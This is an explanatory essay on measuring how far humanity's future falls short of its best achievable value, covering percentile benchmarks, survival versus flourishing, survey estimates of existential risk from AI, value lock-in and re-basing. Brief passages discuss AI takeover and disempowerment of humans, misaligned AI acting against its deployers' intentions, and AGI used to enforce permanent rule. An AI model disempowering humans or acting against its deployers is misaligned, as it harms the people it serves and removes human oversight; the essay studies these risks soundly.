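The same distribution of events can produce a large or small shortfall, depending on how a moral view values those events. Forethought considers a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people in our solar system. On a view where value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would reach only about a 20-billionth of the benchmark, because 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

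Forethought argues that most views on which value has an upper limit are fussy too, although they seem easier to satisfy. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that value is again nearly proportional to resources. If it applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose the view scores them separately, each with its own limit, and that one star system of good lives gets halfway to the upper limit, while one star system of bad things gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation living around 10<sup>22</sup> stars would then reach halfway to the lower limit by devoting just one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources to bad things, so its future as a whole would not be mostly great.

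A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is more easygoing. But it strangely implies that adding one happy star system to a million galaxies in which good and bad exactly balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

Someone unsure which moral view is right might give each view's best feasible future the value 1 and average the results. In Forethought's example, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one view and 0.8 on two others, so with equal confidence in each, the average is about 0.53. But setting every benchmark to 1 assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to cut the proportional view's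 weight to less than a billionth of what it had been in choices about outcomes of a known size, which Forethought finds absurd. The percentile benchmark is therefore good for reporting shortfalls within one moral view but unreliable for comparing them across views.

### Whether anyone will aim at the best outcomes

If good futures are a narrow target, the 99.99th percentile depends largely on how likely people are to aim for it. Suppose futures in which powerful people aim at the best outcomes are worth 100 and all other futures are worth 5. If the chance that they will aim at the best is one in a thousand, the 99.99th percentile is worth 100. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the percentile is worth only 5, so a civilisation that never tries to do better has no shortfall against this benchmark.

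For this reason, Forethought uses different distributions for the benchmark and for the test of fussiness. The benchmark covers all futures, including those in which people successfully aim at the good. The test assumes that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to promote the very best outcomes, so it measures how often a civilisation would reach the target without much deliberate effort.

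Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers how likely that effort is. A narrow target can still be likely to be hit if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, for example, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Humanity might similarly reach a mostly-great future if most people with power came to understand what is good and wanted to promote it, or if some of them did and could trade with the rest.

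The essay gives reasons to doubt that present moral agreement will last. Today, people with different values all want health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. A technologically advanced civilisation could pursue each goal much more precisely, and a life designed for maximum pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy preferences. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual and logical errors, but people who started from different values might still reach different conclusions. Forethought thinks the most likely route to a mostly-great future is partial agreement combined with trade.

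In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments in Forethought's essay raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and further analysis brought it to between 5 and 10 per cent. If most of this value comes from futures close to the best, those futures have a probability of several per cent, and any cut-off from the 99th percentile upwards gives a similar benchmark. If most of it comes from many mediocre futures, the best ones could be much rarer, and the exact cut-off would matter.

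### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell use the percentile benchmark to compare two ways of improving the future. Let S be the probability that nothing locks in a future of almost no value (within 0.001 of zero) by 2100, and let F be the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a lock-in both by 2100 and afterwards. If our actions now don't affect the chance of avoiding one after 2100, the expected value of the future is proportional to S × F.

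In MacAskill's illustration, S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent. Ending non-survival then gains 0.02, while making every surviving future a best feasible one gains 0.72, or 36 times as much. The ratio depends on the estimates. Forethought's range runs from 1.9, if S is 65 per cent and F is 50 per cent, to 9,801, if S is 99 per cent and F is 1 per cent. MacAskill and Trammell suggest a ratio of about 100. The 20 per cent risk of non-survival is illustrative, and MacAskill gives a slightly lower personal estimate in the discussion of his *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* (2025).

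The gain of 0.72 assumes that someone could guarantee a result that now has about one chance in ten thousand. A real agent can raise F only to some lower ceiling c, which is the expected value of a surviving future under the best policy open to that agent. The gain is then 0.8 × (c − 0.1):

| Reachable ceiling | Gain from ending non-survival | Gain from raising F to the ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
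| 1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 |
| 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

The last row can also support the opposite conclusion. MacAskill points out that raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as eliminating every risk to survival, so an agent needs only modest influence over F to match that benefit. A fair comparison must also limit how far an agent can raise S, since nobody can eliminate all the risk. If an agent could raise S only to 90 per cent, the gain from survival would be 0.01, and being able to raise F to about 11 per cent would be enough to match it.

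Changing the benchmark can also change whether a future counts as survival. If only the present solar system mattered, common-sense utopia might be worth 0.8. If value is proportional to resources across 20 billion galaxies, the same future is within 0.001 of zero, so locking it in would count as a failure to survive. S would then be lower and F higher, even though no event had become more or less likely.

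The possibility of aliens also affects F, because Forethought measures value by the difference that Earth-originating life makes. If humanity uses resources that aliens would otherwise have used equally well, that use makes no difference. Suppose that F would be 10 per cent without aliens, that aliens would take half of our resources if we were absent, and that we would share those resources equally if we met. The supplement's formula then subtracts 0.025 from both the expected value and the benchmark, which lowers F to 0.075/0.975, or about 7.7 per cent.

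Multiplying S by F can also mislead if the two are correlated. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. On average, F is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent. But if we learn that our work prevented a catastrophe, the world is 95 per cent likely to be badly run, and the average F falls to 1.9 per cent. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore worth about a fifth of what the original averages suggest.

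### Whether people can improve F

A large gap between F and the benchmark is a reason for action only if someone can narrow it. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that if the case for working on flourishing fails, it is probably because the gap is too hard to narrow. They estimate that such work is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, meaning that a given effort solves a smaller share of the problem. They also think it is 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel out.

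They give several reasons for pessimism. Most people already want to survive, so a warning about extinction can appeal to that desire, but few care whether their distant descendants make a subtle moral mistake. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems need wide agreement. Some of these decisions may also come so late that today's work is irrelevant, or so soon that it has no time to take effect.

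Forethought, by contrast, argues that extremely intractable problems are rare, and that we know too little about a new field to be confident that its problems are among them. MacAskill and Trammell find the history of AI safety the most persuasive evidence for this. A decade ago there was almost nowhere to work on the danger of an AI takeover, and they were very sceptical that anyone could make progress. The field now has dozens of organisations.

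A reader of Forethought's newsletter makes a good objection to this evidence, asking whether we are really any safer now. The growth of AI safety shows that people in a neglected field can learn to use money and talent, but they can do that without making the outcome they want more likely. To test whether F is tractable, we would need evidence that some action changes the long-term future in a known direction.

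That is difficult because a well-meant change could lower F. Forethought notes that digital minds with too few rights might be mistreated on an enormous scale, but with full voting rights they might soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. Work on survival has a similar weakness, since it is valuable only if F is positive, as MacAskill and Trammell assume. But its immediate aim is clearer, because people with very different moral views can agree on whether a pandemic has killed everyone.

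### Surveys and other estimates of lost value

Many published estimates refer to what the future "could have been" without fully defining it. For *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", each for a different reason. The median answer was 20 per cent for a loss due to too little technical safety research, and 30 per cent for a loss due to AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

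The notes to the first question supply part of a benchmark. The comparison is with an otherwise similar world in which humanity makes an enormous research effort, such as ten thousand leading researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years, not with one that receives a perfect AI program from God. This identifies the agent and limits what it knows, but doesn't specify how well humanity would use the research. One respondent assumed that the people building AI might ignore the results. The second question has no such comparison, and another respondent asked which worlds were being compared.

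The word "drastically" also caused confusion. A reader asked whether a future 99.9 per cent as good as possible could count as drastically worse, since even 0.1 per cent of an astronomical value is enormous. Bensinger replied that the question was about a large relative loss. He said that losing one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe, but losing 10 per cent of the reachable galaxies clearly would. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, a future that scores 0.9 on Forethought's scale, the threshold for near-best futures, could then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves's suggested thresholds of 50 and 90 per cent require far larger losses.

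An earlier survey, which one of its organisers describes in the same discussion, had 75 respondents, and their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 per cent. The survey counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including one in which humanity survives but falls "permanently and drastically short of our full potential". This definition specifies who could have acted differently and which decisions they could have changed, but not when or with what knowledge.

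The lower answer is surprising because the definition is broader than Bensinger's, but something other than the wording may explain it. Five of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, where estimates were unusually high, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. The other survey also offered fourteen answers below 10 per cent and only two above 90 per cent, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

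In 2022 Bensinger and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, sorted futures into seven categories. The best, "strong utopia", achieves at least 95 per cent of the future's potential value. They defined the other six, which run from "weak utopia" to "strong dystopia", by concrete descriptions instead of percentages. Soares gave rough probabilities for each category if the future belonged to humans with superintelligent AI, humans without it, aliens with it, or a misaligned AI.

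These categories measure every agent against the potential of one region of space, which extends until the expansion of the universe or another civilisation blocks the way. They don't specify whether "potential" means the most that physics allows or the most that some agent could plausibly achieve, or what knowledge to assume. The definition can change which category a future falls into. In the five-factor model, the greatest conceivable value is 1 and the best feasible future is worth 0.64, so even that future would fall well short of "strong utopia" if potential meant the conceivable maximum.

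A more recent survey avoids the problem by asking instead for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The organisers of a meeting on existential risk put this question to those attending in February 2026. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. On average, they also favoured somewhat more work on better futures (+0.51 on a scale from −2, much less, to +2, much more). The organisers note that the group consists largely of people already worried about these risks.

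The question has a deadline and names two outcomes, but it doesn't cover how much value either would destroy. One respondent wrote that disempowerment might not make the future bad, and another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. A 25 per cent chance of the two outcomes could therefore mean losing a quarter of the future's expected value or much less, depending on what replaced human control.

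## Measuring shortfall after earlier choices have lowered what is achievable

The percentile benchmark covers only what can still happen, so a permanent choice can lower both the value of the future and the benchmark used to judge it. If the first settlers of space divided it badly and nobody could reverse the division, the best outcomes would become impossible and no longer count in the distribution. The remaining futures might then look closer to the best feasible one.

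Re-basing means replacing an old benchmark with one computed from a later reference time. It does little harm when people can undo their mistakes, because they can still reach the old benchmark. The amount of loss it hides therefore depends on how many choices are permanent.

### How choices could become permanent

A process is path-dependent if its result depends on which course it happened to take earlier. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill looks for path-dependent effects that would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and change the future's expected value in a predictable direction. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence. The essay uses Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, under which a feature of the world is locked in at some time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards.

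Under this definition, a ruler who could give up power but almost certainly never will has locked in the regime, even if the best future accessible to humanity is as good as ever.

Past rulers eventually died, and they could not choose the next generation's values or build institutions that reliably served their goals after their death. An essay from Forethought argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work, could remove these limits. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of military and police robots, and store copies of it in many places. If the AGI's goals seemed to drift, the power could reload the original and compare the two. The essay likens this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could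 enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the other's systems.

Rulers might also stop ageing, or copy their minds. People could design their successors, digital or biological, to share their values. A dictator whose subjects had all been designed to approve of the regime would not need to watch them. Individuals might edit their own minds so that no evidence could change a religious or political belief.

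Other developments would remove the shocks that have upset such plans in the past. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly every possible technology, no new invention will overturn its social order. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without one, the balance of power might stop changing if defence became much easier than attack. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that this could happen between star systems, because they are far apart and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy what an attacker wanted. Whoever first received a star system, whether by auction or by getting there first, could then keep it indefinitely.

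A government might make its control permanent without starting from a technology that guarantees it. If it is secure for 10 years, it might use them to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40, a process Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one period to the next. If a regime had a 5 per cent chance of failing in each period, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, or 10,230 years, but would almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk started at 5 per cent and halved each period, the risks would add up to no more than 10 per cent, and the regime would have at least a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever. The decisive event may therefore come long before anyone can enforce permanent rule, and a reference time set just before the final lock-in would be too late to capture the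 loss.

Forethought expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread, to fall by about a third this century. It attributes most of this fall to events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Falling variance would leave later generations less to decide, but it is not itself a loss, since people might lock in something good.

### Whether the effects fade

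A common objection is that, short of causing extinction, today's choices may make no predictable difference in a million years, because empires, religions and laws have changed constantly. Forethought replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, and compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

The essay also questions whether extinction is so different. It estimates a better than even chance that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, it estimates about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances are one half, our part of the universe would stay empty in a quarter of cases. For someone who thinks the replacements would be about as good as us, preventing extinction is then worth 75 per cent less than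 it first appears.

Someone who believes that the effects of everything else fade over time also needs a further argument to treat an AI takeover as a lasting loss. AI systems that killed or disempowered humans would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. Calling the takeover bad in the long run requires judging that this civilisation would be worse than ours, which is a prediction about the lasting quality of a future, not just about whether anyone exists in it.

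In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a dominant power would later face competition from outside, so its values would not last for ever. This is a good reason to doubt that lock-in would be permanent, but a weaker one if defenders can hold star systems against much stronger attackers. Even a regime that lasted only a billion years could waste a great deal.

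Another reply is that early choices do have lasting effects on who holds power, but these effects matter little because any reasonably good civilisation would improve until it was close to the best. Bostrom has suggested something like this. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares the idea to a planet's gravity, which draws in whatever comes near enough, and takes it to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 per cent.

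The best argument for this is economic. Extremely rich people can easily satisfy their selfish wants, whereas a wish to do good can absorb any amount of money. Even a weak moral motive might therefore direct nearly all of a rich civilisation's resources. But *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that some selfish wants have no limit either. Someone might want to collect galaxies, and if many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Moral motives can also be mistaken, and lead people to build endless temples to a god. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments would be persuasive could refuse to hear them.

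An early mistake loses only the time it takes to recover if civilisations converge on good outcomes, but it may lose most of the future's value if they don't. A measure of shortfall should be right in both cases. A benchmark that is reset to what is still achievable after the mistake is right only if civilisations converge.

### How re-basing hides a loss

Suppose one factor in Forethought's five-factor model, perhaps the treatment of digital minds, settles permanently at 0.5. The average future is still worth 0.031, because 0.5 was already that factor's average. But the benchmark, the 99.9th percentile, falls from 0.48 to about 0.33, because the best futures needed a high score on every factor. The average future therefore rises from 6.5 to 9.6 per cent of the benchmark, although its value has not changed.

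If the other factors settle at 0.5 one after another, the apparent progress continues:

| Factors settled at 0.5 | Average future | 99.9th percentile | Share of the re-based benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.48 | 6.5% |
| One | 0.031 | 0.33 | 9.6% |
| Two | 0.031 | 0.21 | 15% |
| Three | 0.031 | 0.12 | 26% |
| Four | 0.031 | 0.06 | 50% |
| Five | 0.031 | 0.031 | 100% |

In the last row, humanity has a perfect score because only one future is still achievable. That future reaches 6.5 per cent of the original benchmark.

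The re-based share is the same whether the factor settles at a good level or a bad one. If the first factor settles at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the average future is worth only 0.006, a fifth of what it is worth at 0.5. The 99.9th percentile also falls to a fifth of its value, about 0.065, so the share is again 9.6 per cent. Against the original benchmark, it is 1.3 per cent. Re-basing also raises the share when the benchmark is the 99.99th percentile. With one factor fixed at 0.5, that benchmark falls from 0.64 to 0.40, and the share rises from 4.9 to 7.9 per cent.

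Economists met a similar problem after the recession of 2008 and 2009. They often judge an economy by its output gap, the difference between what it produces and its potential output, which is what it would normally produce with its resources and technology. In textbooks, a recession lowers output but barely changes potential, so the gap shows how much recovery is still to come. But a long recession can also reduce potential, because firms invest less and people leave the workforce.

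In *Great Recession's long-term damage*, Ball measured the damage by comparing two sets of estimates of potential output from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. One set was from December 2007, which Ball extended to 2015 along its earlier trend, and the other was from May 2014. By 2013, potential output was 4.7 per cent below the old path in the United States and 18.2 per cent below it in Spain. *Long-Term Damage from the Great Recession in OECD Countries* (Ball, 2014) found an average loss of 8.4 per cent for 2015 across 23 countries, weighted by the size of each economy. In most countries, potential output had fallen almost as much as output itself.

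Suppose an economy's potential output would have been 100 without a recession, but it now produces 80. If economists revise its potential down to 82, the output gap shrinks from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent, though output hasn't changed. The smaller figure is useful to a central bank that wants to know how far it can raise spending before prices rise, but it understates how much output was lost because of the recession.

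Keeping the old benchmark requires a forecast of what would have happened otherwise, which forecasters can dispute. *The effect of the global financial crisis on OECD potential output* assumed that productivity would have stayed on its earlier trend but allowed employment to respond to changes in the population. It found a median loss of 2¾ per cent in 2014 across all OECD countries, and 3¾ per cent across the 19 that had a banking crisis. A median isn't directly comparable with Ball's weighted average, but the choice of counterfactual clearly matters. If the boom before 2008 had made the old trend too optimistic, estimates based on that trend overstate the loss.

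Potential output also differs from the best accessible future in that it can recover. Ball thinks a strong expansion might reverse some of the damage by encouraging investment and drawing people back to work.

### Keeping the original benchmark

The remedy is to set the benchmark once, at the start, and record every later fall in what is achievable. The expected value under the best policy suits this purpose because it changes for only two reasons.

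The value of the best policy can change for two reasons: the agent's own choices, and news, which includes chance events and the actions of outsiders. If the agent takes the best available option, its choice leaves the value the same. If it takes a worse one, the value falls by the difference between the two options, assuming the agent does its best from then on. News can raise or lower the value, but if the probabilities are right, its effects average zero, as they do for plain expected value. On average, therefore, the value of the best policy can stay level or fall, but it cannot rise.

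To use this, an evaluator fixes the reference time, the agent, the value scale and the probabilities, and then works out the value of the best policy, W<sub>0</sub>. At each choice, they record its cost, c<sub>t</sub>, which is never negative. At each piece of news, they record the change, n<sub>t</sub>. If V is the value finally reached, then

W<sub>0</sub> − V = (c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + …) − (n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> + …).

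The total shortfall is the value lost to mistakes and bad luck, minus the value gained from good luck. These add up because each step starts from the value where the previous one ended, so the values in between cancel out and no loss is counted twice. The total is still measured against the first benchmark, not a later one.

In the charter example, W<sub>0</sub> is 90, the value of waiting and then adopting the right draft. Committing to A lowers it to 68, and committing to B lowers it to 52. Learning which draft was right then moves it to 100 or 20:

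| What happens | Lost by choice | Lost by luck | Total shortfall from 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to B, and A was right | 38 | 32 | 70 |
| Commit to B, and B was right | 38 | −48 | −10 |
| Commit to A, and A was right | 22 | −32 | −10 |
| Commit to A, and B was right | 22 | 48 | 70 |
| Wait, learn the truth, adopt the wrong draft | 72 | 0 | 72 |

Three of these histories end with shortfalls of 70 or 72. In one of them, most of the loss comes from bad luck after a fairly small mistake, and in another, none of it comes from luck. The re-based shortfall after the last step is zero in every row.

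Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive the general form of this account for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second player called nature. The total reward is then the sum of what the program could expect at the start, the effects of its own actions (skill) and the effects of nature's moves (luck). If two people buy tickets in a fair lottery and one wins, their choices of numbers were equally good and the whole difference in their winnings is luck.

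Averaging over luck leaves a result called the performance difference lemma, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it. The lemma expresses the difference in value between two policies as a sum of differences between single steps. When one of the two is the best policy, the expected shortfall of the other is

W<sub>0</sub> − E[V] = E[c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + …],

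where the averages use the situations that the worse policy actually leads to.

For example, humanity had an expected value of 64.6 when it was equally likely to commit to A or to wait, and would adopt the right draft 60 per cent of the time after waiting. That was 25.4 below the best policy. The lemma splits this loss into two parts. Half the time, humanity commits too early and loses 22, which contributes 11. The other half, it waits and then has a 40 per cent chance of losing 72 by adopting the wrong draft, which contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 72 = 14.4. Poor choices after waiting therefore account for somewhat more of the loss than committing too early.

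Pan and Schökopf's formula also works with other reference policies. If we start from humanity's usual conduct, worth 64.6, then the choice to commit to B loses 12.6, and learning that A was right loses another 32. This measures how much worse things went than people expected. Humanity can also get credit for behaving better than usual, which is impossible when the reference is the best policy.

Whether a loss counts as a mistake or as bad luck depends on whose conduct we are judging. Suppose bloc 1 waits, expecting 79, and bloc 2 then commits to A, which leaves both with 68. The loss of 11 is bad luck for bloc 1, but the two blocs together could have had 90, so for them bloc 2's commitment is a mistake that loses 22. An evaluator who switched agents partway through could leave out part of a loss, so the agent has to stay the same throughout.

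Nobody can work out W<sub>0</sub> for a real civilisation. But to find how much value a single choice lost, we only need to compare two options, and we can often estimate the difference between them much better than the value of either one. A historian can therefore roughly add up the losses from mistakes without knowing W<sub>0</sub>, the total from which they would be subtracted.

### Regret and asymptotic optimality

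The theory of learning agents has two standards, one that uses the original benchmark and one that re-bases it. The first is regret, which *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines as the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best informed policy from the start. Researchers usually require regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The second, asymptotic optimality, compares the agent only with the best policy from its present position and requires the gap between them to shrink towards zero.

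Suppose an agent could earn 1 point a day for ever, but after ten days it falls into an inescapable trap that pays 0.2 points a day. After 1,000 days it has collected 208 points instead of 1,000, so its regret is 792 and grows by 0.8 a day. Once in the trap, though, it does as well as anything in its position could. It satisfies asymptotic optimality for the same reason that humanity has no shortfall the day after adopting the wrong charter: each is compared only with what is still achievable.

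An agent can also do well on regret but fail the other standard. Suppose it chooses an option worth 0 points on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and one worth 1 point on all other days. After 1,000 days it has lost only 10 points, but it keeps making mistakes, so the gap never settles at zero. It does meet a weaker version of that standard from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), which requires only that the average gap approach zero.

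The two standards differ less when agents can recover from their mistakes. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible for a time and then switches to the best policy can eventually do almost as well as one that followed the best policy throughout. In such an environment, and with suitable limits on how the agent discounts later rewards, asymptotic optimality guarantees that average regret tends to zero, and in this sense re-basing is harmless. Without recoverability, no such guarantee is possible in general, because one early mistake can lower the agent's rewards at every later step.

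Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps and even pushes it towards them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that in an environment without a permanent source of near-perfect rewards, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Any action it had stopped trying might, on the next attempt, lead to perfect rewards for ever. So to be sure of doing as well as possible in every environment it might be in, the agent has to keep trying everything, including whatever would destroy it.

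An agent that maximises expected value on its evidence will stop exploring sooner. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. Another has an even chance of never giving a reward; otherwise it gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on. Trying the second button once at the beginning is worthwhile, because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, which is too low to justify another test. The agent may then miss higher rewards that begin at step 200, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. It has made no mistake by a foresight benchmark, which seems the right verdict.

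In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's average regret approaches zero over time even though some errors are irreversible, and that it needs the mentor less and less often. Humanity has no mentor who has watched other civilisations choose their charters, so its nearest substitute is to study which charter to choose before making an irreversible choice.

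### Losses too small to count as catastrophes

Counting every loss also captures the gradual decline that a threshold for catastrophes misses. Ten successive losses of 20 per cent leave 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent, of the original value. Even the 0.1 per cent threshold for a "grand challenge" can miss a large total loss, since about 770 successive losses of 0.09 per cent would destroy half the value.

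Measuring each loss as a percentage of what remains also makes the losses look equally important. If the future is worth 100 points at the start and ten successive losses each remove 20 per cent of what remains, the first removes 20 points and the tenth only 2.7. People who measured losses this way might do as much to prevent the tenth as the first.

Plain expected value would not fall during the decline if everyone had foreseen it, but the value of the best policy would fall each time people failed to prevent a loss they could have prevented.

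The world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* shows how a reasonable aim can produce such a decline. It would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but lose 5 per cent of the future's value through less cultural and moral diversity and more authoritarian control. Accepting it would lower the expected value from 99 to 95, which is a mistake unless the risk removed is above 5 per cent. If the benchmark is re-based after humanity accepts, it also falls to 95, and the government appears to have made the future both safe and perfect.

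Now suppose humanity faces ten such choices in turn, each a chance to remove a separate 1 per cent risk by giving up 5 per cent of the remaining value. If it refuses every time, the future's expected value is 0.99<sup>10</sup> × 100, or about 90. If it accepts every time, survival is certain but the future is worth only 0.95<sup>10</sup> × 100, or about 60. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Someone who followed it would accept all ten times and lose about 30 points of expected value without ever causing such a catastrophe.

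These figures hold only if a free civilisation would make the most of its future. Suppose instead that a free future would be worth 60 under the best policy, but people can expect to achieve only 20. The world government would give them 19 and prevent any later improvement. Accepting it lowers the expected value only from 19.8 to 19, but lowers the value achievable under the best policy from 59.4 to 19. The loss of 0.8 is the right figure if people would never have used their freedom to do better, while the loss of 40.4 measures what they gave up the chance to achieve.

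### Aiming for an intermediate state

If much of the danger lies in closing off good futures too early, people might aim for a society that is well placed to find and reach them. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) uses the word "viatopia" for a stage at which society is heading towards a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. Similarly, travellers lost in the wilderness can see the sense in climbing to higher ground before they know where they should end up.

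The essay contrasts this with utopianism, which chooses an ideal society and aims straight for it, and with protopianism, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Earlier generations' utopias often look terrible to us, and ours may look just as bad to our descendants. Protopianism gives little guidance when many large problems arrive together and a quick gain might deprive people of something better later, as the ten world-government choices do.

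Forethought suggests that a viatopia might have wealth, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe, the ability to cooperate, and institutions in which better arguments tend to win. It might also keep a wide variety of futures possible and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Even viatopia therefore involves a limited kind of lock-in, and its designers could get that part wrong.

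Keeping options open is not enough to put a society on track. In the charter example, waiting keeps the value of the best policy at 90, but if humanity would adopt the right draft only 60 per cent of the time, the expected value is 61.2. A viatopia would need both figures to be high.

*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes several ways to delay irreversible choices, including a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and clauses that require states to reauthorise major treaties. A reauthorisation clause could also improve the charter. Suppose humanity could adopt A now and choose again once it knows which draft is right, and that waiting instead would waste the first tenth of the future's value. Under A, that first tenth is worth 6.8 in expectation. If humanity then chooses well, the rest is worth 90, for a total of 96.8, which is better than either waiting or committing permanently. Even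 if humanity would choose well only 60 per cent of the time, the expected total would be 6.8 + 61.2 = 68, the same as a permanent commitment to A.

Those who benefit from A may use their time in power to make it permanent. If they succeed, the rest of the future is worth 0.9 × 68 = 61.2 instead of 90. When humanity could otherwise be trusted to choose well, the provisional charter is better than waiting only if the chance that they make A permanent is below 6.8/28.8, or about 24 per cent.
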